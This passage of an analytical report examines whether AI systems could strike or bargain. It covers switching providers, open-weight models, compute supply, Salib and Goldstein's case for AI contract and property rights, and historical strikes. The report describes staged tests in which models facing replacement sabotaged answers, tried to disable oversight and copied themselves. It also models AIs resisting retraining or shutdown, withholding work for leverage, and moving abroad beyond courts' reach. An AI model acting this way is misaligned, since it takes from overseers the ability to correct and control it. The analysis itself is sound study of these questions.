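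New suppliers were also slow to arrive. There are mines outside China, but refineries and magnet factories take years to build. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a large stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company expected its new magnet plant to start up in 2028. After China restricted shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

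American concessions came within months. In June 2025 the two governments agreed that China would issue export licences faster and the United States would lift recent restrictions on exports such as chip-design software and ethane. In October China announced much wider controls, which also covered foreign goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. On 30 October Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept its April licensing system. The United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and it halved one of its tariffs.

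The United States had other reasons to compromise, since its own tariffs were raising costs for American firms, but the June agreement is the clearest evidence of leverage, because each side relaxed a restriction on something the other needed. The controls could work without shrinking the American economy as a whole because the losses fell heavily on carmakers and arms manufacturers, who could easily get officials to listen. This fits Hirschman's point that a supplier gains influence through the domestic groups that depend on it.

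Germany could hold out and the United States found it harder, largely because substitutes for gas arrived in months and substitutes for magnets would have taken years. The first example in this report allows a rough estimate of how soon a substitute must arrive to make holding out worthwhile. The city gets 77.5 a day with its provider and 60 without. The provider stops work and demands an extra 5 a day for three years, or 5,475 in all. If the city holds out, it loses 17.5 a day until a rival is ready to offer the original terms. It should therefore refuse if the rival will be ready within 313 days, or about ten months, and pay otherwise. It might hold out somewhat longer, since a city that pays once may face another demand.

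### Rival providers and open-weight models

Switching to another AI model should usually take much less than ten months, and there are several to choose from. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into one capability score. In its May 2026 figures, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model within five points of the highest score. For comparison, OpenAI gained about eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A city that lost access to one company's models could therefore get nearly the same capability from another, much as most customers could when the US government's order led to the suspension of Fable 5. But all four companies are American, so the US government could order them all to stop.

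Open-weight models offer a way round such an order. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run a copy. A developer can refuse to release the next version, but it can't switch off a copy the city already runs on its own computers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. An earlier Epoch AI comparison put the lag at three months.

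The real lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a gap of roughly three to seven months since early 2025. It cautions that the standard tests give models only simple tools, not the specialised coding programs they learned to use in training.

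Even an eight-month lag would do little harm to a city whose systems already worked well eight months ago, because the substitutes would roughly match the best models of that time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its rapid growth. The lag would matter more if the city had recently given AI systems work that older models cannot do. It would also matter in contests, such as defending a water company's network against attackers who have the newest model.

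After finding a replacement model, the city still has to connect it to city records, rewrite its instructions, and test it on cases where a mistake could kill someone. If the old provider holds the notes that its systems made about every lift and water main, the replacement starts without them. A tool with several suppliers already connected, such as Cursor, can switch in a day, but a hospital that needs a regulator to approve the new system may take most of the ten months.

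Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a European or Indian city that adopted them would rely on China for improvements. The city's copy would keep working if the improvements stopped, but it might contain trained refusals that nobody had noticed. Open weights therefore help against AI systems withdrawing their own labour mainly by letting the city choose among models that were trained differently.

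### Spare computing capacity

A copied model is useless without chips to run it on. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes in four-bit form, far more than an ordinary office computer can handle. If many cities switched to it in the same week, they would compete for the same data centres.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the supply of and demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Two recent Nvidia chip models, which together make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6. Estimated demand was 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

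The wide range for supply comes mostly from the length of the requests. There is plenty of spare capacity if each contains 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000, as in some long agent tasks, capacity falls to 500 million and may already be too small. Epoch AI also found that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold. If that continued, demand would catch up with even a threefold surplus in about a year. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind current demand are.

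Rental prices suggest that AI chips are still scarce, though less clearly than before. Over the year to autumn 2026, the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose by 60%, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Then in late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. SpaceX, which rents out chips, cut its short-term price for small groups of newer chips from about $15 to $10–12 per chip per hour. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was bringing prices for small customers closer to what large ones already paid, and did not see a collapse.

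Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said prices were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and were still rising for larger ones (IT之家, *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). He has an interest in keeping prices up, but if he is right, a country looking for replacements could not find enough chips, even though a city that needed a few hundred probably could.

The importance of spare capacity depends on how many providers stop at once. The table below shows a hypothetical case with four equal providers whose models can immediately do each other's work. It uses the earlier formula with a 5% cost share and an elasticity of 0.2, the least favourable value in the previous table.

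| Who stops | Capacity in normal use | Shortage of AI work | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 80% | 6% | 0.4% |
| One of four | 95% | 21% | 1.9% |
| Three of four | 80% | 69% | 37% |
| Three of four | 95% | 74% | 46% |

If one provider stops, the other three absorb most of its customers, and the economy loses less than 2% even when spare capacity is scarce. If three stop, the last one has far too few chips, and the amount of spare capacity beforehand makes little difference. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong when the threat comes from a single operator, or from one company's models refusing to work, but much weaker when it comes from a government with authority over most of the providers.

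Customers can make the remaining computing capacity go further by moving routine work to smaller models, which need much less of it for each answer. Epoch AI expects ordinary users to do this anyway if capacity runs short. Customers could also rent the chips that a withdrawing provider leaves idle, but only if another company owns the chips and the provider has stopped paying for them.

A city can download a replacement model in hours, but a new repair robot has to come from a factory, and a rival's software may not run on the robots the city already owns. If the first replacement robots took a year to arrive, the city would pass the ten-month point at which paying becomes cheaper, unless it found enough human mechanics in the meantime.

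## The view that machines should be allowed to contract and refuse

An operator whose system refuses to work would normally retrain it, replace it or switch it off. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this becomes dangerous once AI systems are capable enough to resist. They propose that the law should let such systems make contracts, own property and sue. They think people would be safer if machines could pursue their goals by selling their work.

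The proposal concerns AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and that can anticipate what others will do. These systems also have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, meaning they have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a fight. The proposal does not assume that machines are conscious or deserve kindness.

### The conflict game

Under current law an AI system is its owner's property and has neither rights nor duties. If a system shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner will want the replacement. A system that can plan ahead would foresee this and have reason to resist, because it can't pursue its current goals after someone deletes it or changes them. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models slipped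 mistakes into their answers, and tried to disable oversight and copy themselves to other servers. The scenarios were staged, so they show that models sometimes resist replacement but not how often they would in ordinary use.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs".

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
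| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for the AIs whatever humans do. It gets them 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans hold back. The same reasoning applies to humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

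Only the order of the figures matters, and it rests on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those at stake, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

They define a human attack to include shutting a system down or retraining it, so in their model an operator that breaks a machine strike by retraining the strikers has attacked them. Retraining a dispatch system that can't retaliate is routine maintenance, however, and the table applies only when the system could do serious harm in return. Threatening such a system with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to delete or change it.

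### Why a promise not to harm AIs is not enough

A simpler reform would forbid owners to delete AI systems or change their goals without consent, but would still let owners make them work all the time. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans either exploit AIs or leave them alone, and AIs either obey or attack. If the legal protection moves a payoff of 1,500 from humans to AIs, obedient AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs then do better by obeying than by attacking, which would get them 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting AIs than by leaving them alone, which would get them 3,000.

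This peace is fragile. The AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000, so a one-sided human attack has to be worth more than 4,000 to begin with. If it is worth 3,999, no level of protection works. It would also be risky for humans to stop exploiting the AIs, because the AIs could then gain 5,000 by attacking.

The promise also lacks credibility. Humans lose a unit for every unit of protection they give, so the AIs have reason to expect humans to break the promise when keeping it means giving up a lot. If humans also believe that AIs are growing stronger, they may want to attack while they can still win. AIs that expect this will attack first, which returns both sides to the original game.

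### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein's alternative relies on deals that benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Whoever performs first risks getting nothing in return. Contract rights remove the incentive to cheat by letting the victim sue. AIs also need property rights to protect what they earn, and the right to sue over deliberate damage to deter customers from bargaining by threatening to destroy them.

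A contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other would not work, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a smaller contract, such as one for a single vaccine. In the model, each such deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a lasting reason to keep the peace.

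That total leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/*d*. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, *d* must be below 0.06%. The yearly discount, including any risk that trade will break down, must then be below about 20% with one deal a day, or about 3% with one deal a week. These limits would be higher if each deal brought bigger gains.

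Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack. If one side expects the other to attack, its best reply is to attack too. Suppose peaceful trade is worth *V* to each side and the AIs think humans will keep the peace with probability *p*. Trading is worth *pV* to the AIs, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better for them only if *p* is greater than 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). If *V* is 5,001, they would have to be 99.9% sure that humans will keep the peace. The threshold falls to 50% if *V* is 6,000 and 17% if it is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large and recommend granting rights early, while AIs are still weak, as a sacrifice that would signal that humans mean to cooperate.

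### Where the power to refuse comes in

Under bare protections, a system that dislikes its terms can only obey or attack. A right to make contracts includes a right to turn them down, which gives the system a peaceful way to object. At present an owner can forbid the system to bargain, keep anything it earns from a bargain, and threaten to delete the system. Salib and Goldstein write about contracts rather than strikes, but an owner could use the same powers to defeat a strike. In the city example, the operator receives all of the provider's 22.5 a day under Nash's formula. A system with contract and property rights could refuse to work until it got a share.

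The right to refuse work might give AI systems a lot of leverage. Salib and Goldstein think the first human-level AI could act as a single decision-maker even if it ran as millions of copies. If it did, a city would be buying all its maintenance from one seller, which could lawfully refuse to renew the contract. The lifts would then stop just as they would in an unlawful strike. The proposal is therefore meant to reduce the risk of violence in exchange for a greater risk of stoppages, and cities would still need a fallback.

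### Would machines keep trading with people?

AIs have a reason to remain peaceful only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to become better than people at every task that AIs value, but think trade could continue because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half-hour is worth $500. Likewise, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work.

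This works only if the AI is short of something that people don't need. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which people need to live, would do better to take it and let people starve.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a repair takes an AI one hour of chip time or a person five hours. If an hour of chip time is worth $50, the AI will pay a person up to $10 an hour. If chips become plentiful and that value falls to $2, it will pay at most 40 cents an hour. Salib and Goldstein argue that human help becomes more valuable as AIs become more capable, but their argument depends on chips staying scarce.

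Treating AIs as one player also makes a weakness in the argument harder to see. In the model, an attack on humans ends all trade, but several AIs with different goals could still trade with one another afterwards and would lose only what people had contributed.

Evidence from human societies that trade promotes peace is encouraging but limited. Salib and Goldstein report that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These studies all concern people, who can't copy themselves or take over all of each other's work.

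### Would courts bind both sides?

AIs would have to trust courts run by people. Salib and Goldstein don't think this requires giving AIs the vote. Foreign companies and immigrants can't vote in many elections, yet governments seldom tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy a profitable trade.

The proponents' own history of broken property rights includes a counterexample, the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and frightened off foreign traders. This hurt Portugal's economy, but the king and nobles could do little to stop it. A government could treat rich machines the same way, even if most people would be worse off.

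People, in turn, would have to be able to enforce judgments against AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights make this easier, because a court can fine a system that has money or bar it from certain kinds of business. That works while the system depends on assets and markets within the court's reach. A system that had copied itself abroad and held its wealth there would be less exposed to these penalties.

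Their advice on timing also contains a tension. They want to grant rights as soon as AIs can use them sensibly, which today's systems can't always do. One customer, for example, talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. They answer the worry that early rights would be hard to take back by saying that people would unite to override those rights after a frightening attack. That may be true, but a peaceful AI could then lose its rights because of another AI's actions, so it would have reason to doubt those rights from the start.

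### If machines came to own most property

The law already gives corporations the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs. In a critical report, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) accepts that lawyers could use precedents on corporate rights to argue for AI personhood. But a corporation's profits eventually reach human shareholders, whereas an AI with property rights could keep its earnings and reinvest them. If AIs owned 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half in about 30 years.

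Salib and Goldstein reply that rich AIs would still have reason to avoid war. In their example, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. But if the AIs were strong enough to win nine times out of ten, they could expect 72% from war and humans only 8%. Peace would still be possible, but humans would keep at most 28% and might have to settle for little more than 8%. The argument is about preventing violence, and it doesn't show that people would get a large share of the wealth.

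Owning property would also strengthen machines in a labour dispute. A system with savings could pay for its own electricity while refusing to work. If machines also owned the spare chips and robots, a city looking for replacements would have to get them from machines.

### If rights strengthened a hostile system

An AI could use its earnings to buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference for weak systems, which people can control anyway, or for overwhelmingly strong ones, which have nothing to fear from people. For systems in between, they think conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights postpone it. They concede that the delay could be disastrous if a moderately powerful AI used it to become unbeatable.

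Much depends on whether conflict is that likely. If conflict without rights were certain and people would lose half the time, granting rights would reduce the danger as long as the chance of the AI later becoming unbeatable and attacking was below 50%. If conflict were only 20% likely, that chance would have to be below 10%. Salib and Goldstein's claim that rights are harmless for weak systems is also partly true by definition, because they would probably not count a system as weak if it needed only a little money to become dangerous. An official deciding whether to grant rights wouldn't know in advance which kind of system they were dealing with.

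Their main safeguard is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and require them to record how they use computing power. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, they would set the penalty by how much it helped the AI escape control. They also oppose giving AIs rights to reproduce, improve themselves, or keep their affairs fully private. For emergencies, they suggest that people keep some way to make an attack less worthwhile for AIs, such as an imperfect off switch or a means of crippling the production of advanced chips.

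### Refusals that developers already permit

No AI system has these economic rights today, but developers do allow some refusals. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end a conversation. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude may end a conversation only after repeated refusals and attempts to change the subject have failed, and not if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, effective from 12 November and enforced with the same tool. The ban exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic had not published figures on how often Claude ends conversations.

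Claude can also decline particular tasks. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which describes the values it wants the model to have and is used in training. Under the passages quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but should be open about declining, as a "transparent conscientious objector". If it helps, it should do its best or make clear where it is falling short, which rules out a disguised slowdown. Claude may refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*.

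An individual refusal of this kind differs from a strike because the model isn't withholding work to gain something else. If a model declines to approve a lift with a cracked cable, replacing the cable removes the objection, and the model gains nothing. If it refused to approve any lift until the city gave it more computing time, it would be withholding work it had no objection to as a way of bargaining. A strike also usually needs enough participants to hurt the other side, whereas a user whose conversation has ended can start another. Thousands of copies with the same training might still refuse the same task at once, but the city could end that stoppage by fixing the fault, without giving the models anything in return.

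### The case for machines that never bargain

Those who oppose machine bargaining worry most about what a system might ask for. An obvious demand would be a promise not to retrain it, and people who kept that promise would be unable to fix the system if its values turned out to be wrong. Leverage would also be just as useful to a system with bad values as to one with good values, and the operator might be unable to tell which it had.

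Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* makes a similar argument for accepting correction. Training is imperfect, so a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of development, and to put this above its other ethical principles even when it is confident that it is right. The document says this is not "blind obedience". Claude may object to an instruction, but shouldn't act to prevent the appropriate people from stopping or correcting it.

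Salib and Goldstein are concerned with systems for which such training has failed. A system that only pretended to accept correction would still have reason to attack once it was strong enough, and asking it not to bargain wouldn't remove that reason. But if the training works, their proposal could undo some of its benefits, because a system that can sue over its deletion may delay an urgent shutdown. A government could require an independent review before any permanent deletion while letting the operator pause the system at once. This would protect the system from a careless owner, but pausing it would still stop the lifts.

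A workforce that never bargains also leaves its power with whoever gives the orders. Human officials and soldiers can refuse an abusive command, and a model that may decline harmful work preserves part of that check. But its operator can retrain it to comply, and a model that accepts correction would not resist. The check would then depend on laws and outside inspectors to limit what operators may train their systems to do.

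## What strikes by workers in key positions achieved

The four views disagree largely about facts. Sceptics expect customers to replace the missing work before they have to concede. People who think machines could bargain expect the machines to stay united long enough to do serious harm. Those who place the power with owners and governments expect the state to override any stoppage it dislikes, while Salib and Goldstein's proposal needs a state that would let a lawful refusal stand. AI systems have never held a real strike that could settle these points, but human strikers have often found out whether their employer could replace them in time, whether they could stay united, and whether the government would give way.

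### Power that comes from position

The most relevant strikes are those in which a small group stopped many other people's work. The American labour economist John Dunlop saw many of these as a wartime official responsible for preventing them. In 1949 he wrote that unions succeed when their members hold a strategic position, by which he meant "sheer bargaining power by virtue of location and position in the productive process" rather than skill. This is usually called positional power, the ability to disrupt production because of where one works in it. *Labor Power and Strategy*, a New Politics review of the historian John Womack's book of the same name, traces the idea from Dunlop to the present.

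Womack argues that production is most vulnerable where its parts join. Cleaners in an office tower need no rare skill, but the tower soon becomes unusable without them. During the 1937 sit-down strike at General Motors, workers gained the upper hand when they occupied a single engine plant.

The damage from a strike often takes time to spread along the supply chain. *The Cost of Upstream Strikes* describes an aerospace strike that cut off supplies to an aircraft factory. The factory began mass layoffs after 26 days. Its assembly costs rose by 47% during the strike and stayed high for months.

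Most of the workers at that factory belonged to a different union, which was not on strike, and the episode caused a split between the two unions. At General Motors after 1937, a walkout in one department could likewise leave another without work. This is a drawback of positional power for the people who use it, because the further a stoppage spreads, the more workers lose pay over somebody else's demand.

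### Measuring it

The Italian sociologist Perrone (1983), in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike*, looked for a way to measure this power without counting strikes, because a strong union may never need to strike and a weak one may strike out of desperation. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. Marticorena and D'Urso (2021) explain his reasoning in *El poder de los/as trabajadores/as*. If industry A needs what industry B makes, but B needs nothing from A, the same amount of conflict should count for more in B.

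Suppose power stations sell 30% of their output to railways and 10% to laundries, and railways sell half of theirs to factories. Laundries and factories sell only to households. A strike that stops 100 units of laundry work counts as 100. A strike that stops 100 units of electricity also takes 40 from the power stations' direct customers. The factories then lose half of the railways' 30, which adds 15 and brings the count to 155. Perrone calculated both a direct measure, like the 40, and a total that followed the effects through the rest of the economy.

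He found that industries with more positional power paid higher wages but did not strike more often. Among industries with similar power, strikes were more likely where wages were low. One explanation is that the threat of a strike was enough to raise wages, which fits the basic bargaining model, in which two well-informed sides settle without a stoppage. But industries that supply many others, such as electricity, also tend to have expensive equipment and skilled staff, so they might pay well even if nobody could strike.

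Wallace, Griffin and Rubin (1989), in *The Positional Power of American Labor, 1963–1977*, applied the method to the United States. They distinguished an industry's power as a supplier, whose customers run short when it stops, from its power as a buyer, whose own suppliers lose sales. Barrera Insua and Marshall (2019), in *Poder sindical en la negociación salarial*, made the same distinction for 32 Argentine sectors between 2006 and 2010. Sectors with above-average power as suppliers paid about 29% more in one version of their model and 38% more in another, after allowing for union membership, the frequency of wage disputes and firm size. Power as a buyer made no clear difference, whereas Wallace and colleagues had found that it mattered in the United States.

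Barrera Insua and Marshall also found that among sectors with the same level of positional power, those with more wage disputes paid higher wages. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong unions only need to threaten strikes. The study covered 32 sectors and lacked adequate data on workers' skills, so it can't show that position caused the higher wages. But its results make it less likely that Perrone's finding was peculiar to Italy.

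All of these measures are in money terms, so they can miss a cheap input that nobody can do without, such as the magnets in a car. Samartzidis, Mundt and Schulz try to address this in *Input specificity and labor's bargaining power* by measuring how specialised each input is. The tables also leave out stocks of goods, and they sort workers by industry rather than by job. Dispatchers may be a tiny part of every industry, so the tables don't show that most industries would stop without them. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a conference paper from August 2026, combines the tables with employment figures to trace how a stoppage in one occupation would spread to others. That approach would suit AI better, because one model can do the same job in every industry at once.

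### Coal, oil and the routes they took

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that coal helped bring mass democracy to industrial countries and that the switch to oil later weakened democracy. By the late nineteenth century, whole cities depended on coal that came from a few mining districts along a few railways and canals. Miners worked in small groups underground, where managers could not easily watch them, and were used to making their own decisions. Together with railwaymen and dockers, they could cut off most of a country's energy. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. Mitchell thinks governments conceded votes, union rights and social insurance partly because workers could cut off the energy supply.

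Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, and they worked above ground under supervision. Pumps and pipelines replaced much of the labour of miners and railwaymen. Tankers could change course at sea, so when workers at one oilfield went on strike, buyers turned to another. Mitchell compares the coal network to a branching tree and the oil network to a grid, in which supplies can often flow round a blockage. He also argues that American officials promoted oil in Europe after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners' unions.

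Coal miners didn't always win their strikes. In 1926 British miners stayed out for months after the other unions had abandoned a nine-day general strike, and returned on worse terms. Strikes could still be powerful in the oil industry. In late 1978 a strike by Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million and helped bring down the Shah. War and party competition also helped extend the vote to more people, so it's hard to tell how much coal contributed.

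The British miners' later strikes support Mitchell's point about routes, which is easier to defend than his history of democracy. In 1972 the miners won a large pay rise after seven weeks, when power stations were running short of coal. Before the 1984 strike, the government built up coal stocks at the power stations, and during the strike the stations burned far more oil. Most miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working. The strike lasted a year and failed. The miners did the same work as in 1972, but the country could now manage for much longer without their coal.

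### Four stoppages compared

Four other disputes varied more in who took part and what they wanted. In October 1972 Chilean truck owners stopped work over a plan for a state trucking company in the far south, and shopkeepers and professionals who opposed President Salvador Allende joined them. In May 1974 the Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant trade unionists in Northern Ireland, called a strike against a new government in which unionists shared power with Irish nationalists. American air traffic controllers walked out in August 1981 for higher pay and a 32-hour week. In September 2000 British farmers and hauliers blockaded refineries and fuel depots to protest against the tax on fuel.

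| | People involved | Duration | Fallback | State response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1972 | About 40,000 truck owners, plus shopkeepers and professionals | Nearly 4 weeks | Loyal drivers and requisitioned trucks, coordinated by telex | Emergency rule, then military officers in the cabinet | Some concessions; Allende stayed in office |
| Ulster, 1974 | A small core of power workers; many thousands of others stayed away from work | 2 weeks | Almost none for electricity | No talks; troops took over petrol stations late on | The power-sharing government fell |
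| US controllers, 1981 | About 13,000 | 2 days until the dismissals | Supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers | Dismissed over 11,000 strikers | The union lost everything |
| UK fuel, 2000 | Perhaps 2,000–3,000 | About a week | A few days' fuel at petrol stations | Emergency powers and pressure on oil companies | A freeze in fuel tax two months later |

The smallest groups won the most, so the number of strikers explains little about the results, and whether the other side could manage without them explains more. In Northern Ireland, most of the electricity came from one power station, Ballylumford, where nearly all the workers were Protestants. The strikers first reduced its output to about 60% of normal and later helped bring the province's supply down to about a third. The British army did not have enough technicians to run the station. By cutting the supply in stages, the strikers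 kept hospitals running and could still threaten a complete shutdown.

The American government had spent more than a year preparing to replace its controllers, whose position had seemed equally strong. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 from the armed forces took over. Within about a week, airlines were operating roughly three-quarters of their scheduled flights. The authorities made the work easier by restricting private planes and limiting traffic at the busiest airports. Fewer than 6,000 people could do the most valuable part of a job that had previously employed some 17,000. Staffing took most of a decade to return to normal, which was longer than the strikers could wait.

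In Chile, the fallback depended partly on information. Allende's government had hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn, a computer-aided system for running state industry. Its control room was unfinished, but its telex machines already connected factories across the country with Santiago. During the stoppage, officials used them to find out which roads were open, where trucks were available and what each factory lacked. Participants later recalled traffic of about 2,000 messages a day.

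Eden Medina's history of Cybersyn, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), credits the network with helping the government to survive the stoppage. The 200 trucks that Cybersyn is popularly said to have used to beat 40,000 truck owners would have been less than 1% of the owners' fleet, so they could only have carried the most urgent goods. The government also requisitioned vehicles, and volunteers helped to move supplies. The stoppage ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet and the government made promises to the truck owners. They stopped work again in the summer of 1973, and the armed forces overthrew Allende that September.

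The British fuel protesters relied on petrol stations keeping little fuel in stock. Few protesters blocked tankers, but many tanker drivers refused to drive past them, and the oil companies did not force them to. Motorists then rushed to fill up, and within days most of the country's roughly 13,000 petrol stations had run out. Oil reaches British drivers through a few dozen refineries and depots, even if, as Mitchell argues, it moves through something like a grid at sea.

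### Holding together, and facing the state

A key position gives workers little power unless they can act together. Santibáñez Rebolledo (2016), in *Posiciones estratégicas y fuerza obrera*, examined more than twenty strikes by the dockers who loaded Chile's saltpetre, then one of the country's most important exports. They worked at the most vulnerable point of the export route, but this did not reliably make them strong. The labour researcher Katy Fox-Hodess, as summarised in New Politics, finds that port unions tend to be weak in countries where unions are generally weak.

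All four groups stayed together long enough to cause disruption, but in different ways. In Ulster, loyalist paramilitaries put up barricades and threatened people who went to work. Support was patchy on the first day but grew later. When the head of Britain's trade union federation led a march back to work, only about 200 people joined him. The Chilean truck owners had richer allies. A US Senate committee later found that, in at least one case, money from the Central Intelligence Agency had reached them through a private group, against the agency's rules. The American controllers were united but had few allies. The pilots' union told the public that flying was safe, and pilots kept flying.

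Fox-Hodess also argues that the more strategic an industry is, the more likely the state is to intervene. A government can't easily ignore a stoppage that affects everybody, but it doesn't always intervene to resist the strikers. President Reagan had strong reasons to resist when air traffic controllers struck in 1981. Federal law barred them from striking, and a concession would have encouraged other federal unions, including those of the much larger postal service. Schelling's argument about a party with many negotiations to consider applied here to the government instead of the union.

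In Northern Ireland, by contrast, the British minister refused to talk to the strikers, and the power-sharing government collapsed. Its head, Brian Faulkner, wanted negotiations and resigned when the minister would not hold them. The strikers did not immediately get the new elections they demanded, but they had made the existing government unworkable. Northern Ireland did not have another power-sharing government until 1999. A stoppage may therefore be better at ending an existing arrangement than at obtaining a new one.

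The British government made no tax concession while the fuel blockades lasted. The protesters went home but gave the government 60 days to act. On 8 November it announced a freeze in fuel tax and tax cuts for lorries and cleaner fuel. Much of the protesters' leverage thus came from the prospect of a second blockade. The government had also prepared for one by arranging with the oil companies and the police to keep tankers moving. The follow-up protests that month had little effect.

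Four famous disputes can't establish a general rule, since people remember dramatic victories and defeats better than ordinary settlements, but they do provide clear exceptions to each view. The substitutes that sceptics expect were available to American airlines but not to Ulster's power stations, and a government with an army could not save an administration in Belfast.

### How automation weakens the strike

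The dispute at American ports in 2024 was partly about whether dockworkers would keep their positional power. In June the International Longshoremen's Association, the union for ports on the East and Gulf coasts, broke off talks with employers after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to process lorries without union labour. On 1 October about 45,000 dockworkers from Maine to Texas went on strike.

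The Conference Board, a business research group, had estimated that a one-week strike would cost the US economy $3.78 billion, or about $12,000 a day for each striker. Each striker gave up about $312 in basic pay for an eight-hour day, so by this estimate each dollar of basic pay given up cost the rest of the country about $38. Analysts at JPMorgan put the economy's loss seven or eight times higher.

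Employers could not replace the dockworkers in time, and the strikers held together. Whether the government would intervene was harder to predict. In 2002, President George W. Bush used the federal Taft-Hartley Act to reopen West Coast ports after employers locked out the workers. In 2022, President Biden and Congress blocked a national rail strike. But in 2024, five weeks before an election, Biden declined to use the Taft-Hartley Act and publicly pressed the employers to offer more. The strike ended on its third day. Employers agreed to a raise of about 62% over six years, up from their earlier offer of nearly 50%, which would take basic pay from $39 an hour to $63.

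The dockworkers and their employers put off the issue of automation until January 2025, when another strike was close. Their contract, which runs to September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers may bring in partly automated cranes, but the terms both sides announced require new technology to come with protection for union jobs. Employers got more room to modernise, while the dockworkers used their bargaining power to slow the introduction of machines that would weaken it.

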